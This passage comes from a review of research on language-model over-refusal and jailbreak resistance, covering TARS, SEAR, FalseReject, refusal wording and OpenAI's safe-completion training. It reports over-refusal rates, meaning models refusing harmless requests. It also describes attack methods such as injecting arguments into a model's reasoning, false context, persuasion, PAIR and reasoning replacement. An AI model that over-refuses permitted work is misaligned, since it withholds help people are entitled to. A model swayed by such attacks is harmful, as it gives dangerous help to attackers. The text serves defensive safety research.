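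As the copied part grew from one direction to 16, it contained more of the model's information about morality, and the score for moral judgment rose from 0.05 to 0.66. The score for refusal reached 0.27 with three directions and then stopped rising, ending at 0.24. Copying a single direction that represents harm gave a refusal score of 0.33. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to leave out much of what the model uses when asked whether something is wrong.

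That would leave room for improvement, and it fits what Uppaal and colleagues observed in GPT-5.4, which often recognised the risk in a request it had already answered unsafely. The evidence is still thin. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between judgment and refusal included zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most clearly harmful requests in one test, so its refusal mechanism may be unusually crude.

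Other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal depended on about as much of the moral information as judgment did (0.85 and 0.79), and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive. If Llama's refusals already depend on that information, strengthening the connection would help little. Nobody has yet shown that strengthening it in OLMo-3 would reduce either error, and it could not help the model detect a convincing lie.

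Reasoning before answering could bring more information into a model's decision, but it can also mislead the model. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. An argument that the request was harmful made the model refuse all seven benign requests. An argument that the request was innocent made it comply with six out of ten requests it had consistently refused, and with five out of ten when repeated. Users of ordinary chat services can't normally write the model's reasoning, so these figures don't measure how often their own arguments would succeed.

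## Training on paired prompts and training to reason

When deciding whether to refuse, OLMo-3 seemed to leave out much of what it could judge about a request, so training might help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones by getting them to use more of that information. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One trains a model on harmful prompts alongside harmless ones that resemble them, so that it can't do well by reacting to a topic or an alarming word. The other trains a model to reason about a request before answering it.

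### Harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted political persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same election. Persuasion here means text the user asks the model to write, and nobody tried to persuade the model itself.

In one run, training on refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate on harmful political prompts from 9.5% to 84.8% and cut its average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%.

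The team then added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful training prompts, each on the same topic but with a different purpose. In an invented example, a request for messages that frighten older people out of voting would be paired with a question about how older people can vote by post. Training taught the model to refuse the harmful prompts and penalised it when its answers to the harmless ones drifted from those it would have given before training.

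The table compares models trained with and without the counterparts on 1,539 new pairs. The values in the last two columns come from the threshold model's formulas.

| Training data | Refuses harmful half | Refuses harmless half | d | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without harmless counterparts | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| With harmless counterparts | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The threshold for refusing rose, and refusal of harmful prompts fell by four percentage points. If only the threshold had changed, refusal of harmful prompts would have fallen much further, to about 54%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better discrimination between harmful and harmless prompts, which is what paired data should produce.

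It is less clear how far the improvement extends. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, though from separate source prompts, and the team had not finished checking for near-duplicates. The experiment used one topic, one main model and one random seed. None of the tests measured resistance to persuasion attacks or false context separately.

Other harmless training data reduced over-refusal on XSTest, which is less similar to the political prompts. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced training answers written by another model with Qwen's own, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2% and unsafe responses rose modestly. Training on 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording also reduced over-refusal, but the paper is inconsistent about whether unsafe responses rose or fell.

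They also cite ThinkSafe, a method that seems to have avoided the trade-off on the same model. ThinkSafe trained Qwen3-8B on general harmful prompts. In its published results, the trained model gave unsafe responses 5.6% of the time on average across the three benchmarks and over-refused 1.2% of the time on XSTest. Both rates are lower than before the training, although the two teams may not have used identical test settings.

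### FalseReject and answers that count as right on both sides

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides only the harmless half of such pairs, with 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. One language model writes a prompt that sounds harmful, and another judges whether it is. The prompt is kept only if at least one model in a test pool refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. People also reviewed the 1,100 prompts set aside for testing.

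Each training answer in FalseReject separates the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answers the safe one in detail and warns about the unsafe one. The team trained five small models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The general examples were either ordinary instructions or long chains of reasoning.

The next table shows two of the models. "Safe" is the share of harmful prompts that the model refused or answered only in a safe, partial way. The harmful prompts come from Sorry-Bench, a separate safety test. "Helped" is the share of harmless prompts that the model answered fully or in a safe, partial way.

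| Model and general data | Safe, without / with | Helped on FalseReject, without / with | Helped on OR-Bench-Hard, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instructions | 95% / 96% | 57% / 99% | 45% / 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 92% / 95% | 66% / 99% | 53% / 77% |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 33% / 98% | 97% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 44% / 97% | 97% / 100% | 98% / 100% |

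The models trained on instructions also became more helpful outside the training distribution, but by a smaller margin. Llama improved by 41 percentage points on FalseReject's own test and by 20 on OR-Bench-Hard.

The large gains in these scores don't establish that the models got better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, because a safe, partial answer counts as correct for both. A model could score 100% on both without telling them apart if it always helped with the harmless interpretation and warned about the harmful one. The training answers teach this style, which would also explain why the reasoning models became so much safer even though every prompt FalseReject added was harmless.

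Such answers may still serve users better than refusals, and OpenAI's safe-completion training also rewards partial help. But whether a partial answer counts as safe depends heavily on the grader. Uppaal and colleagues found that many answers without concrete instructions were unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues report that FalseReject training maintained or improved resistance to three attacks. Two of them, GCG and AutoDAN, search automatically for text that makes a model comply, and the third supplies the beginning of the model's reply. None of the three uses persuasion or a false claim about the user.

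### How the wording of refusals affects over-refusal

Training responses to harmful prompts usually begin with a stock apology and then explain the refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the apology itself causes over-refusal. They trained four models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful prompts, changing only the form of the response. Some responses had both parts, while others had only the explanation. In a further version, the explanation named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior".

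AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain plainly harmful requests. The last column of the table shows the average across four jailbreak-style benchmarks. Over-refusal includes partial refusals and evasive answers.

| Model | Training response | Complies, AdvBench | Complies, MaliciousInstruct | Over-refusal, XSTest | Complies, jailbreak-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Apology and explanation | 2% | 2% | 61% | 21% |
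| Llama 3.1 8B | Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explanation naming the act | 4% | 5% | 20% | – |
| Mistral 7B | Apology and explanation | 1% | 0% | 51% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | Explanation only | 4% | 6% | 25% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | Explanation naming the act | 6% | 8% | 17% | – |

Removing the apology roughly halved over-refusal on both models. Llama seems to have become better at distinguishing harmful prompts from safe ones, while Mistral seems mostly to have become more willing to answer. Calculated from the AdvBench and XSTest rates, d rises from about 1.8 to 2.6 for Llama but only from 2.3 to 2.4 for Mistral. These estimates are rough because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages.

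The jailbreak results are more encouraging. If training had only raised the threshold for refusal, compliance should have increased more for disguised requests than for plain ones. Instead, compliance on the jailbreak-style benchmarks fell by about one point on both models. However, these benchmarks mix direct requests with several kinds of disguise, so the average doesn't show the effect on persuasion or false context specifically.

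Repeating the same opening in every refusal seems to contribute to over-refusal. When Kim and Kim replaced Llama's apology with the neutral opening "Thank you for asking!", over-refusal was still 56%, compared with 45% when they used 15 differently worded refusals. They argue that when every harmful prompt leads to the same opening, the model learns to connect that opening with alarming words in the prompt.

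To test this, they added the refusal sentence only to training responses for prompts containing one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. When they chose a different word, it still answered at least 88%. The evidence was weaker for "money". Llama answered 36% of the "money" questions when "money" was the chosen word and 42% when it wasn't, a difference of three questions out of 50.

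The gains extended beyond the training examples to XSTest and another independent set of harmless questions. When Kim and Kim put example responses in the prompt instead of training the model, leaving out the apologies also reduced Llama's over-refusal on XSTest, from 48% to 19%.

### Reasoning before answering

In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety guidelines before it answers. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The hope is that a model with time to consider a request will depend less on how the request is worded.

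Reasoning doesn't guarantee this. When Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 88% of the FalseReject prompts, more than any other model. Two other reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, answered fewer than the average model without reasoning.

OpenAI did not publish its full procedure, so Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, developed an open one called TARS. They began with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and trained it briefly on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning about harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts followed. The reward for each output was:

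- on a harmful prompt: r_f × r_s
- on a harmless prompt: r_f × r_n

The format score r_f is 1 if the output contains a properly marked reasoning section and 0 otherwise. The safety score r_s is 1 minus the answer's highest harm score, or 1 if that harm score is below 0.1. Another model assigns the helpfulness score r_n, which is between 0 and 1.

The harmless prompts were essential. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the model learned to treat refusal as always safe. Its reasoning became shorter, and it refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football.

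They also varied the share of harmful prompts in the mixture from 10% to 90%. Larger shares made the model more resistant to attacks but also more likely to refuse harmless questions. This is the familiar trade-off, which the threshold model describes as movement along a frontier. But at a given level of over-refusal, TARS resisted attacks better than models trained on the same prompts by copying reasoning examples, by learning from ranked pairs of responses, or by reinforcement learning without reasoning. In the threshold model's terms, combining reasoning with reinforcement learning moved the frontier outward.

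The gain extended to XSTest, whose questions differ from the OR-Bench prompts used in training. The attack score is an average over four attacks, including Zeng and colleagues' single-message persuasion attack. TARS is therefore one of the few training methods tested on persuasion, but Kim and colleagues don't report that result separately. They do report some results for PAIR, the prompt-revising attack. When the models completed their reasoning, the TARS model resisted 94% of these attempts, compared with 73% for the model trained to copy reasoning examples.

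### Is the reasoning a rubber stamp?

Kim and Kumar (2026), who also worked on TARS, argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that reasoning in current models often acts as a "rubber stamp" for an answer the model would have given anyway. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3 7B and GPT-OSS-20B) and used an automatic moderation system to score the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately.

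Most of the reasoning never explored the harmful request. When it did, the answer tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar compare this with mathematics, where a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. They suggest that a model that cannot recover from a harmful idea in this way will avoid such ideas altogether, and will then refuse ambiguous requests without working out what the user wants.

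The experiment supports the observation better than it supports the explanation that the model had already decided. All the prompts were harmful, so cautious reasoning may have been the right response to them. A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Reblitz-Richardson did this with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models in the experiment, and found that inserting arguments into its reasoning often reversed its decision, so the reasoning affects the answer at least in that model.

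### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Kim and Kumar designed a method, SEAR, that trains a model to explore a harmful request in its reasoning and then return to a safe answer. Let M be the highest score that the moderation system gives a piece of text in any category of harm. On harmful prompts there are two rewards:

- for the reasoning: r_h = min(M(reasoning), 0.3)
- for the answer: r_s = 1 − M(answer)

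The first reward increases as the reasoning becomes more harmful, up to a limit of 0.3. The second increases as the answer becomes safer. On harmless prompts, the whole output receives a helpfulness reward, r_i, which also penalises refusal.

Their first version added r_h and r_s and applied the total to the entire output. This failed because the model soon learned to give safe answers, so r_s was nearly the same for every output and the remaining differences in the total came from r_h. Training therefore kept making the reasoning more harmful than necessary. This spread to harmless prompts, where the reasoning also became more harmful and the answers less helpful.

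They next ignored outputs whose answers were already as safe as possible. Now the reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. An invented example shows why. Suppose the model gives two responses to a harmful prompt:

| Response | r_h | r_s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reasoning, safe answer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmful reasoning, harmful answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The training algorithm compares each output's score with the average for the same prompt and strengthens the outputs that score above it. When each response gets a single total score, the algorithm strengthens everything in the first response, including the cautious reasoning, and weakens everything in the second, including the exploration. Safe reasoning and safe answers usually occur together, so the model rarely produces the desired combination for training to reinforce.

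The final version compares the two parts separately. Tokens in the reasoning receive only r_h, and tokens in the answer receive only r_s. In the example, training strengthens the second response's reasoning and the first response's answer. Over many prompts, the model can learn to combine them. With this change, the reasoning became moderately more harmful during training while the answers stayed safe.

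### SEAR's results

Kim and Kumar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with versions that used other rewards. They measured safety s as the average share of PAIR and GCG attacks that a model resisted, and compliance c as the average share of harmless prompts that it didn't refuse on XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress, a test about national security risks. They then combined the two:

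score = √((s² + c²) / 2)

The table also gives results for an attack that replaces the beginning of the model's reasoning with harmful reasoning from another model. Those scores are the average safety of the final answer on two sets of harmful prompts, where 1 is completely safe.

| Model | Combined score | Replaced reasoning, ClearHarm | Replaced reasoning, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAR 1.5B | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
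| Both rewards added together, 1.5B | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Reward for the answer only, 1.5B | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| TARS 7B | 0.909 | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | – | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 0.752 | 0.659 |

The third row is the team's reproduction of TARS at the same size. SEAR beat both this reproduction and the much larger TARS 7B on the combined score. The over-refusal tests used prompts different from those in the training data, so the result also holds outside the training distribution.

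But the combined score doesn't show how a model did on each measure, which matters most for a trade-off. A score of 0.930 could mean that a model succeeded 93% of the time on both measures, or that it resisted every attack but refused about 15% of harmless prompts. Uneven results score higher under the formula, so a model that refused everything would still get 0.71. Kim and Kumar don't give separate scores for each attack or each over-refusal test, so we can't tell where SEAR gained most.

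Separating the rewards also has a fairly small advantage. Adding them gave a combined score only 0.02 lower and nearly the same protection when an attacker replaced the reasoning. Each of the three 1.5B models is an average of four training runs, and the scores don't show how much the individual runs differed.

SEAR's tests don't include the persuasion attack used on TARS or a dedicated test of false context. PAIR may produce requests that use persuasion or false context, but the results don't isolate them. Replacing the model's reasoning is a different kind of attack from either.

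Another problem with deliberately producing harmful reasoning is that the safety scores cover only the final answer. In one published example, SEAR works through a plan for blackmail before refusing to help. Anyone who can read the reasoning, as users of an open model can, may find the harmful help there.

### Training on disagreeable users

Persuasion works partly through social pressure, so a model might resist it better after being trained on conversations in which pressure doesn't lead to agreement. Cheung and Yang (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They were responding to evidence that training a model to sound warm also makes it more likely to go along with what users say.

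GPT-4o rewrote ordinary conversations to make the user sceptical, blunt and hard to please, and the assistant's replies warm and calming. In a comparison set, only the assistant's replies were changed, to make them warmer. Neither set used safety labels or extra examples of refusal.

The table shows how often each model gave a response that the test counted as harmful. The first test has 300 direct harmful requests. The second has 100 harmful requests without an attack and 165 attacks of six kinds, including persuasion.

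| Model | Direct: original | Direct: warm | Direct: disagreeable user | Mixed attacks: original | Mixed attacks: warm | Mixed attacks: disagreeable user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 56% | 28% | 88% | 82% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 36% | 27% | 78% | 78% | 72% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 38% | 52% | 42% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 49% | 41% | 78% | 32% | 38% |

The paper states that the method improved both measures on all four models, but its figures don't support this. SmolLM3 and Qwen complied slightly more often with direct requests than the original models did, and Qwen did worse on the mixed attacks than it did with warm training. The clearest improvement was on Llama.

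In a second experiment with mental-health conversations, the method did better than warm training on both tests for all four models. The training conversations were very different from the attacks, so the benefit doesn't depend on training on similar prompts. But Cheung and Yang don't give a separate result for persuasion, and their main tests used only single messages, so those tests can't show whether a model trained this way would hold out against someone who kept arguing.

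They also didn't measure over-refusal, which is a serious omission given how they scored responses. A program counted a response as harmful if it contained no recognised refusal phrase, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. Some published responses suggest that the models became less helpful. One model, when asked about torture, replied that it wasn't sure what the phrase "to torture someone" meant. In another conversation, a model answered five questions about a security tool with the same general overview, although some of the questions were harmless.

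## OpenAI's safe-completion training

Most of the training methods described so far teach a model when to refuse. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025 and used for GPT-5, concentrates on what the answer contains. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and compares it with ordinary refusal training.

### One request in two wordings

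Yuan and colleagues begin with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a small amount of pyrotechnic material from a distance. The first is worded like an engineering calculation, and the second asks more directly how to do it. OpenAI's o3, an earlier reasoning model trained either to comply or to refuse, answered the first in full and flatly refused the second.

At least one of those decisions was wrong. If the details are too dangerous to give out, o3's answer was harmful compliance. If they are acceptable to give out, its refusal was over-refusal. Neither prompt states a purpose, and a fireworks technician could have sent either. The wording changed how suspicious the request looked, but not what someone could do with the answer.

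An attacker could exploit the same weakness with false context. Adding a made-up sentence about a licensed fireworks show would make the request look more innocent, but the answer would be just as useful to the attacker.

When asked for the calculation, GPT-5 didn't give the figures. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. Both an attacker and a technician who needed the figures would get much less from this than from o3's answer. Röttger and colleagues might well have scored it as a full refusal. Yuan and colleagues print GPT-5's reply to only one of the two wordings, so the example doesn't show that GPT-5 treats them alike.

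### How the training works

OpenAI first rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, a model refused any prompt that looked too much like a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance by giving step-by-step guidance or solving a practical problem. A model may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not instructions.

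Training then has two stages. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt along with the written policy for its category, such as privacy or hate, and produces reasoning and an answer. Another model, which can also see the policy, removes the unsafe examples. The model in training learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone, so it has to learn the policy itself. OpenAI took this procedure from deliberative alignment, but replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of response:

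- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives, when the model can't safely fulfil any part of the request

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers and two scoring models grade them. The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance with it. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can earn it by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The reward is their product:

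r = h × s

Suppose someone asks how to open a certain type of lock without its key. The person could be a homeowner, a locksmith or a burglar. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation of the lock's weakness, with advice on safer locks and finding a locksmith | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

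The bounded answer gets the highest reward because the product is high only when both scores are fairly high. Refusal training has no such middle option. It rewards either the full answer or the refusal, depending only on whether the prompt is judged acceptable.

The outcome still depends on how strictly the scoring model applies the policy. If it gave the full instructions a safety score above 0.54, they would earn the highest reward. A stricter scorer therefore trains the model to give less detail to burglars and locksmiths alike. The trade-off now concerns how much detail to include as well as whether to answer.

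Honest and dishonest people who send identical text still get the same reply, but a bounded answer, unlike a yes-or-no decision, can be more useful to some of them than to others. A homeowner who wants a better lock may need nothing else, while a burglar still lacks the instructions they would need. This doesn't help a locksmith, who needs the same details as the burglar.

It also depends on the general answer really being safe, and Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers to dual-use prompts often weren't.

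The method still depends partly on the user's intent. Under the policy, if a user clearly states a harmful aim, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give. A user who conceals the aim can therefore still get an answer that would otherwise be refused, though ideally one limited to general information. False context might get the user more than that, because both scoring models take the prompt as input along with the answer, and a convincing story could affect their scores.

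### The controlled experiment

To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues built two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training, but the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data were the same.

OpenAI tested both models on about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT users. All the prompts were on safety-related topics, and about two-thirds were on illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, and automatic graders marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. Safe answers also received a helpfulness score from 1 to 4.

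The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. On benign prompts, safety was about the same and helpfulness again rose slightly. On malicious prompts, overall safety was also similar, while helpfulness rose by more than one point.

The dual-use result is the most relevant here because both models had the same amount of safety training. The safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. Some increase isn't surprising, because a model that tries to offer something useful has more opportunities to say too much than one that flatly refuses.

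The helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks. A flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so adding safety advice to refusals could by itself raise the average by a point. Fewer flat refusals of malicious prompts would not mean less over-refusal.

Scoring helpfulness only on safe responses can also produce a gain when no user receives more help. Suppose a model receives 100 dual-use prompts. It refuses 50, scoring 1 each, answers 30 fully and safely, scoring 4 each, and answers the other 20 fully but unsafely. The 80 safe responses, which include the refusals, have an average helpfulness of about 2.1. If retraining turned the 20 unsafe answers into safe, partial ones that score 3, and changed nothing else, the average would rise to 2.3 even though 20 users would get less help than before.

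A separate test avoided this problem because human reviewers compared all the answers, including unsafe ones. The test used 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which or seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The share of answers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

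So the gain in helpfulness doesn't come only from leaving out unsafe answers. But the reviewers hadn't sent the prompts and may not have known what an expert in the subject needed. A well-organised answer could seem helpful to them even if it withheld the one figure a technician needed.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on 620 biology prompts for which a detailed answer could be dangerous, including some that only seemed dangerous to answer. The two models did equally well on safety, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. On dual-use prompts in general, the safe-completion model was also safer.

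### o3 and GPT-5

The comparison of released models shows larger gains, but they are harder to attribute to the training. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, differs from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training. On the 9,000 prompts, its rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful for all three kinds of prompt.

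Human reviewers again agreed with the automatic graders. The reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. For helpfulness, they preferred GPT-5's answer 56% of the time and o3's 32%.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how serious the failures were. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The grader for this test considered both the severity and the likelihood of the possible harm, without access to OpenAI's policy.

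These percentages are shares of the unsafe answers, so 14.7% isn't the rate at which GPT-5 gave dangerous help. Because GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, its overall rate of moderate and high harm must have fallen by at least about two-thirds. An ordinary attack success rate could miss much of this improvement, since it counts a vague unsafe answer and a detailed one equally. Unsafe answers also became less severe in the controlled experiment, which makes it more likely that the new training contributed.

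### How GPT-5 did against attacks

Some of the ChatGPT users in these tests surely concealed what they wanted, but the 9,000 prompts were not designed to measure the effect of false context or persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results that come closer to measuring this. In one test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into prompts that its models should refuse. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

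| Model | Non-violent crime | Violence | Abuse, disinformation and hate | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 Main | 6.6% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

GPT-5 Thinking resisted known jailbreaks better than o3, which already rarely failed. GPT-5 Main, the faster version without extended reasoning, did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in three of the four categories. Both versions of GPT-5 had safe-completion training, so that training alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model more resistant.

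GPT-5 Main did improve significantly on illicit prompts in another OpenAI test, which used conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI credits safe-completion training with helping the model handle ambiguous intent. The training may therefore help more with requests whose purpose is unclear than with forbidden requests inside a jailbreak.

The closest test of false context involved 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement or security. They tried to get o3 and GPT-5 Thinking to help plan violent attacks, talking to both at once without knowing which was which. Their common tactics included posing as authority figures and claiming a legitimate safety need. They judged GPT-5 Thinking the safer of the two 65.1% of the time.

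OpenAI attributes this result to the amount of detail in the answers and to safe-completion training. That fits the method's aim, since users gain less from a false claim if the model withholds operational detail from everyone. But the test measured which of two models testers preferred, not how often attacks succeeded. A model can win the comparison by giving help that is slightly less dangerous, and testers could also prefer one of two harmless answers. The test also didn't include real security staff making the same claims honestly, so it doesn't show whether they would also get less help.

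There is even less evidence on persuasion over longer conversations. Microsoft's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, found GPT-5 Thinking highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks. Multi-turn attacks tailored to the model sometimes succeeded, but they took a lot of effort and generally produced only moderately harmful answers.

### Independent tests

Researchers outside OpenAI have reached mixed conclusions about whether GPT-5 over-refuses. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 models on health prompts that resembled harmful ones, reports the least favourable result. GPT-5 refused 66.8% of the hardest prompts, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 mini refused 74.2%, compared with 60.3% for its predecessor, o4-mini. The GPT-5 models were also among the best at refusing openly harmful prompts. A lower threshold for refusing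 would produce both results.

The over-refusal figures are doubtful, however, because some of the supposedly harmless prompts may be harmful. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests, instructing it to keep the original intention and avoid language that would trigger moderation systems. Seven moderation models then checked each rewritten prompt, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four classified it as harmless. People had checked the categories of the original requests, but not the rewritten prompts.

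One rewritten prompt asks how to reinterpret the colours in a skin image to support a false story about it. Fifteen models, including GPT-5, refused. If a prompt like this is a disguised request to fabricate medical evidence, those models were right to refuse, and the benchmark wrongly counts their refusals as over-refusal. Qwen-Max's excellent score, a refusal rate of only 0.1% on the hardest prompts, would then partly reflect a failure to detect disguised harmful requests.

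The scoring is also a poor fit for safe completions. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. GPT-5 began its answer about fireworks by apologizing and saying it couldn't help with the details, so such a search would probably count the answer as a refusal regardless of what followed. Zhang and colleagues also list GPT-5 among the models that often gave at least a partial safe answer. Since its refusal rate was two-thirds, some of its answers must have counted as both refusals and safe answers.

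*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* reports more favourable results from a test of instructions for a care robot. The GPT-5 models were among those that carried out the fewest harmful instructions, and they refused harmless ones no more often than much less safe models did.

Neither of these tests shows whether GPT-5 gives safe completions when it should. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tried to measure this by asking 18 models to describe images that contained a written harmful request. A safe completion had to describe the image and warn about the dangerous text without spreading it. GPT-5 gave safe completions only 2.2% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 Nano, did so 12.9% of the time. GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the images, compared with 70% for GPT-4.1, which gave safe completions 0.2% of the time.

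GPT-5 refused far less than GPT-4.1, but it mostly described the image without the required warning. This is weak evidence of dangerous behaviour, because repeating a harmful question is different from answering it. A program that only read the text aloud would also fail the test. The result does suggest that what GPT-5 learned about giving bounded answers to written requests didn't carry over well to this unusual task.

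### When a safe answer leaves too much out

A bounded answer can also harm an honest user by omission. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios and scored their answers for harm from dangerous statements (commission, 0 to 3) and from leaving out what the person needs (omission, 0 to 4). GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, averaged 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission. The omission score overstates the model's caution, because many of its answers were empty after it reached the length limit, and an empty answer received the maximum of 4.

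With those empty answers excluded, omission harm was still 0.41 points higher when a patient asked than when a doctor asked about a similar case. All the other models for which Gringras reports this comparison also gave the doctor more information. This is bad for patients, and it suggests that someone could learn more by pretending to be a doctor. The paired prompts also differed in wording and clinical detail, so the claimed profession may explain only part of the gap. Gringras chose scenarios in which caution and good care conflict, so the scores don't represent ordinary medical questions.

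Graders may overlook this kind of harm. A detailed evaluation found 551 answers that left out something important, but the study's main automatic judge gave 87% of them a perfect omission score. Two doctors using the same scoring rules agreed with the judge at least about as well as they agreed with each other, so the rules probably caused the problem. OpenAI's helpfulness graders used different rules, and nobody has tested whether they also miss what a bounded answer leaves out.

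OpenAI has also continued to train its models to refuse. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious about dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

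## Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers

OpenAI's method changes the model that answers the user. A developer can also add a classifier, a separate system that reads the request and the answer, scores how harmful they look, and blocks the exchange if the score is above a threshold. The developer can adjust that threshold without retraining the model, and so can make the model itself less likely to refuse while relying on the classifier to stop attacks in a few dangerous subjects.

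Together, the two layers let through fewer attacks than either would alone, but they also refuse more harmless requests. Suppose a model complies with 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 5% of attacks. If their errors were independent, only 0.5% of attacks would get past both. If the model refuses 0.1% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks another 0.4%, the combined over-refusal rate is 0.5%. Attacks that get past the model may be more likely than others to get past the classifier, so real protection is probably weaker than this example suggests.

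### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the design that Anthropic's later safeguards follow. The design starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution, though it is separate from the document that describes Claude's character. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and the classifiers are trained on these examples. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

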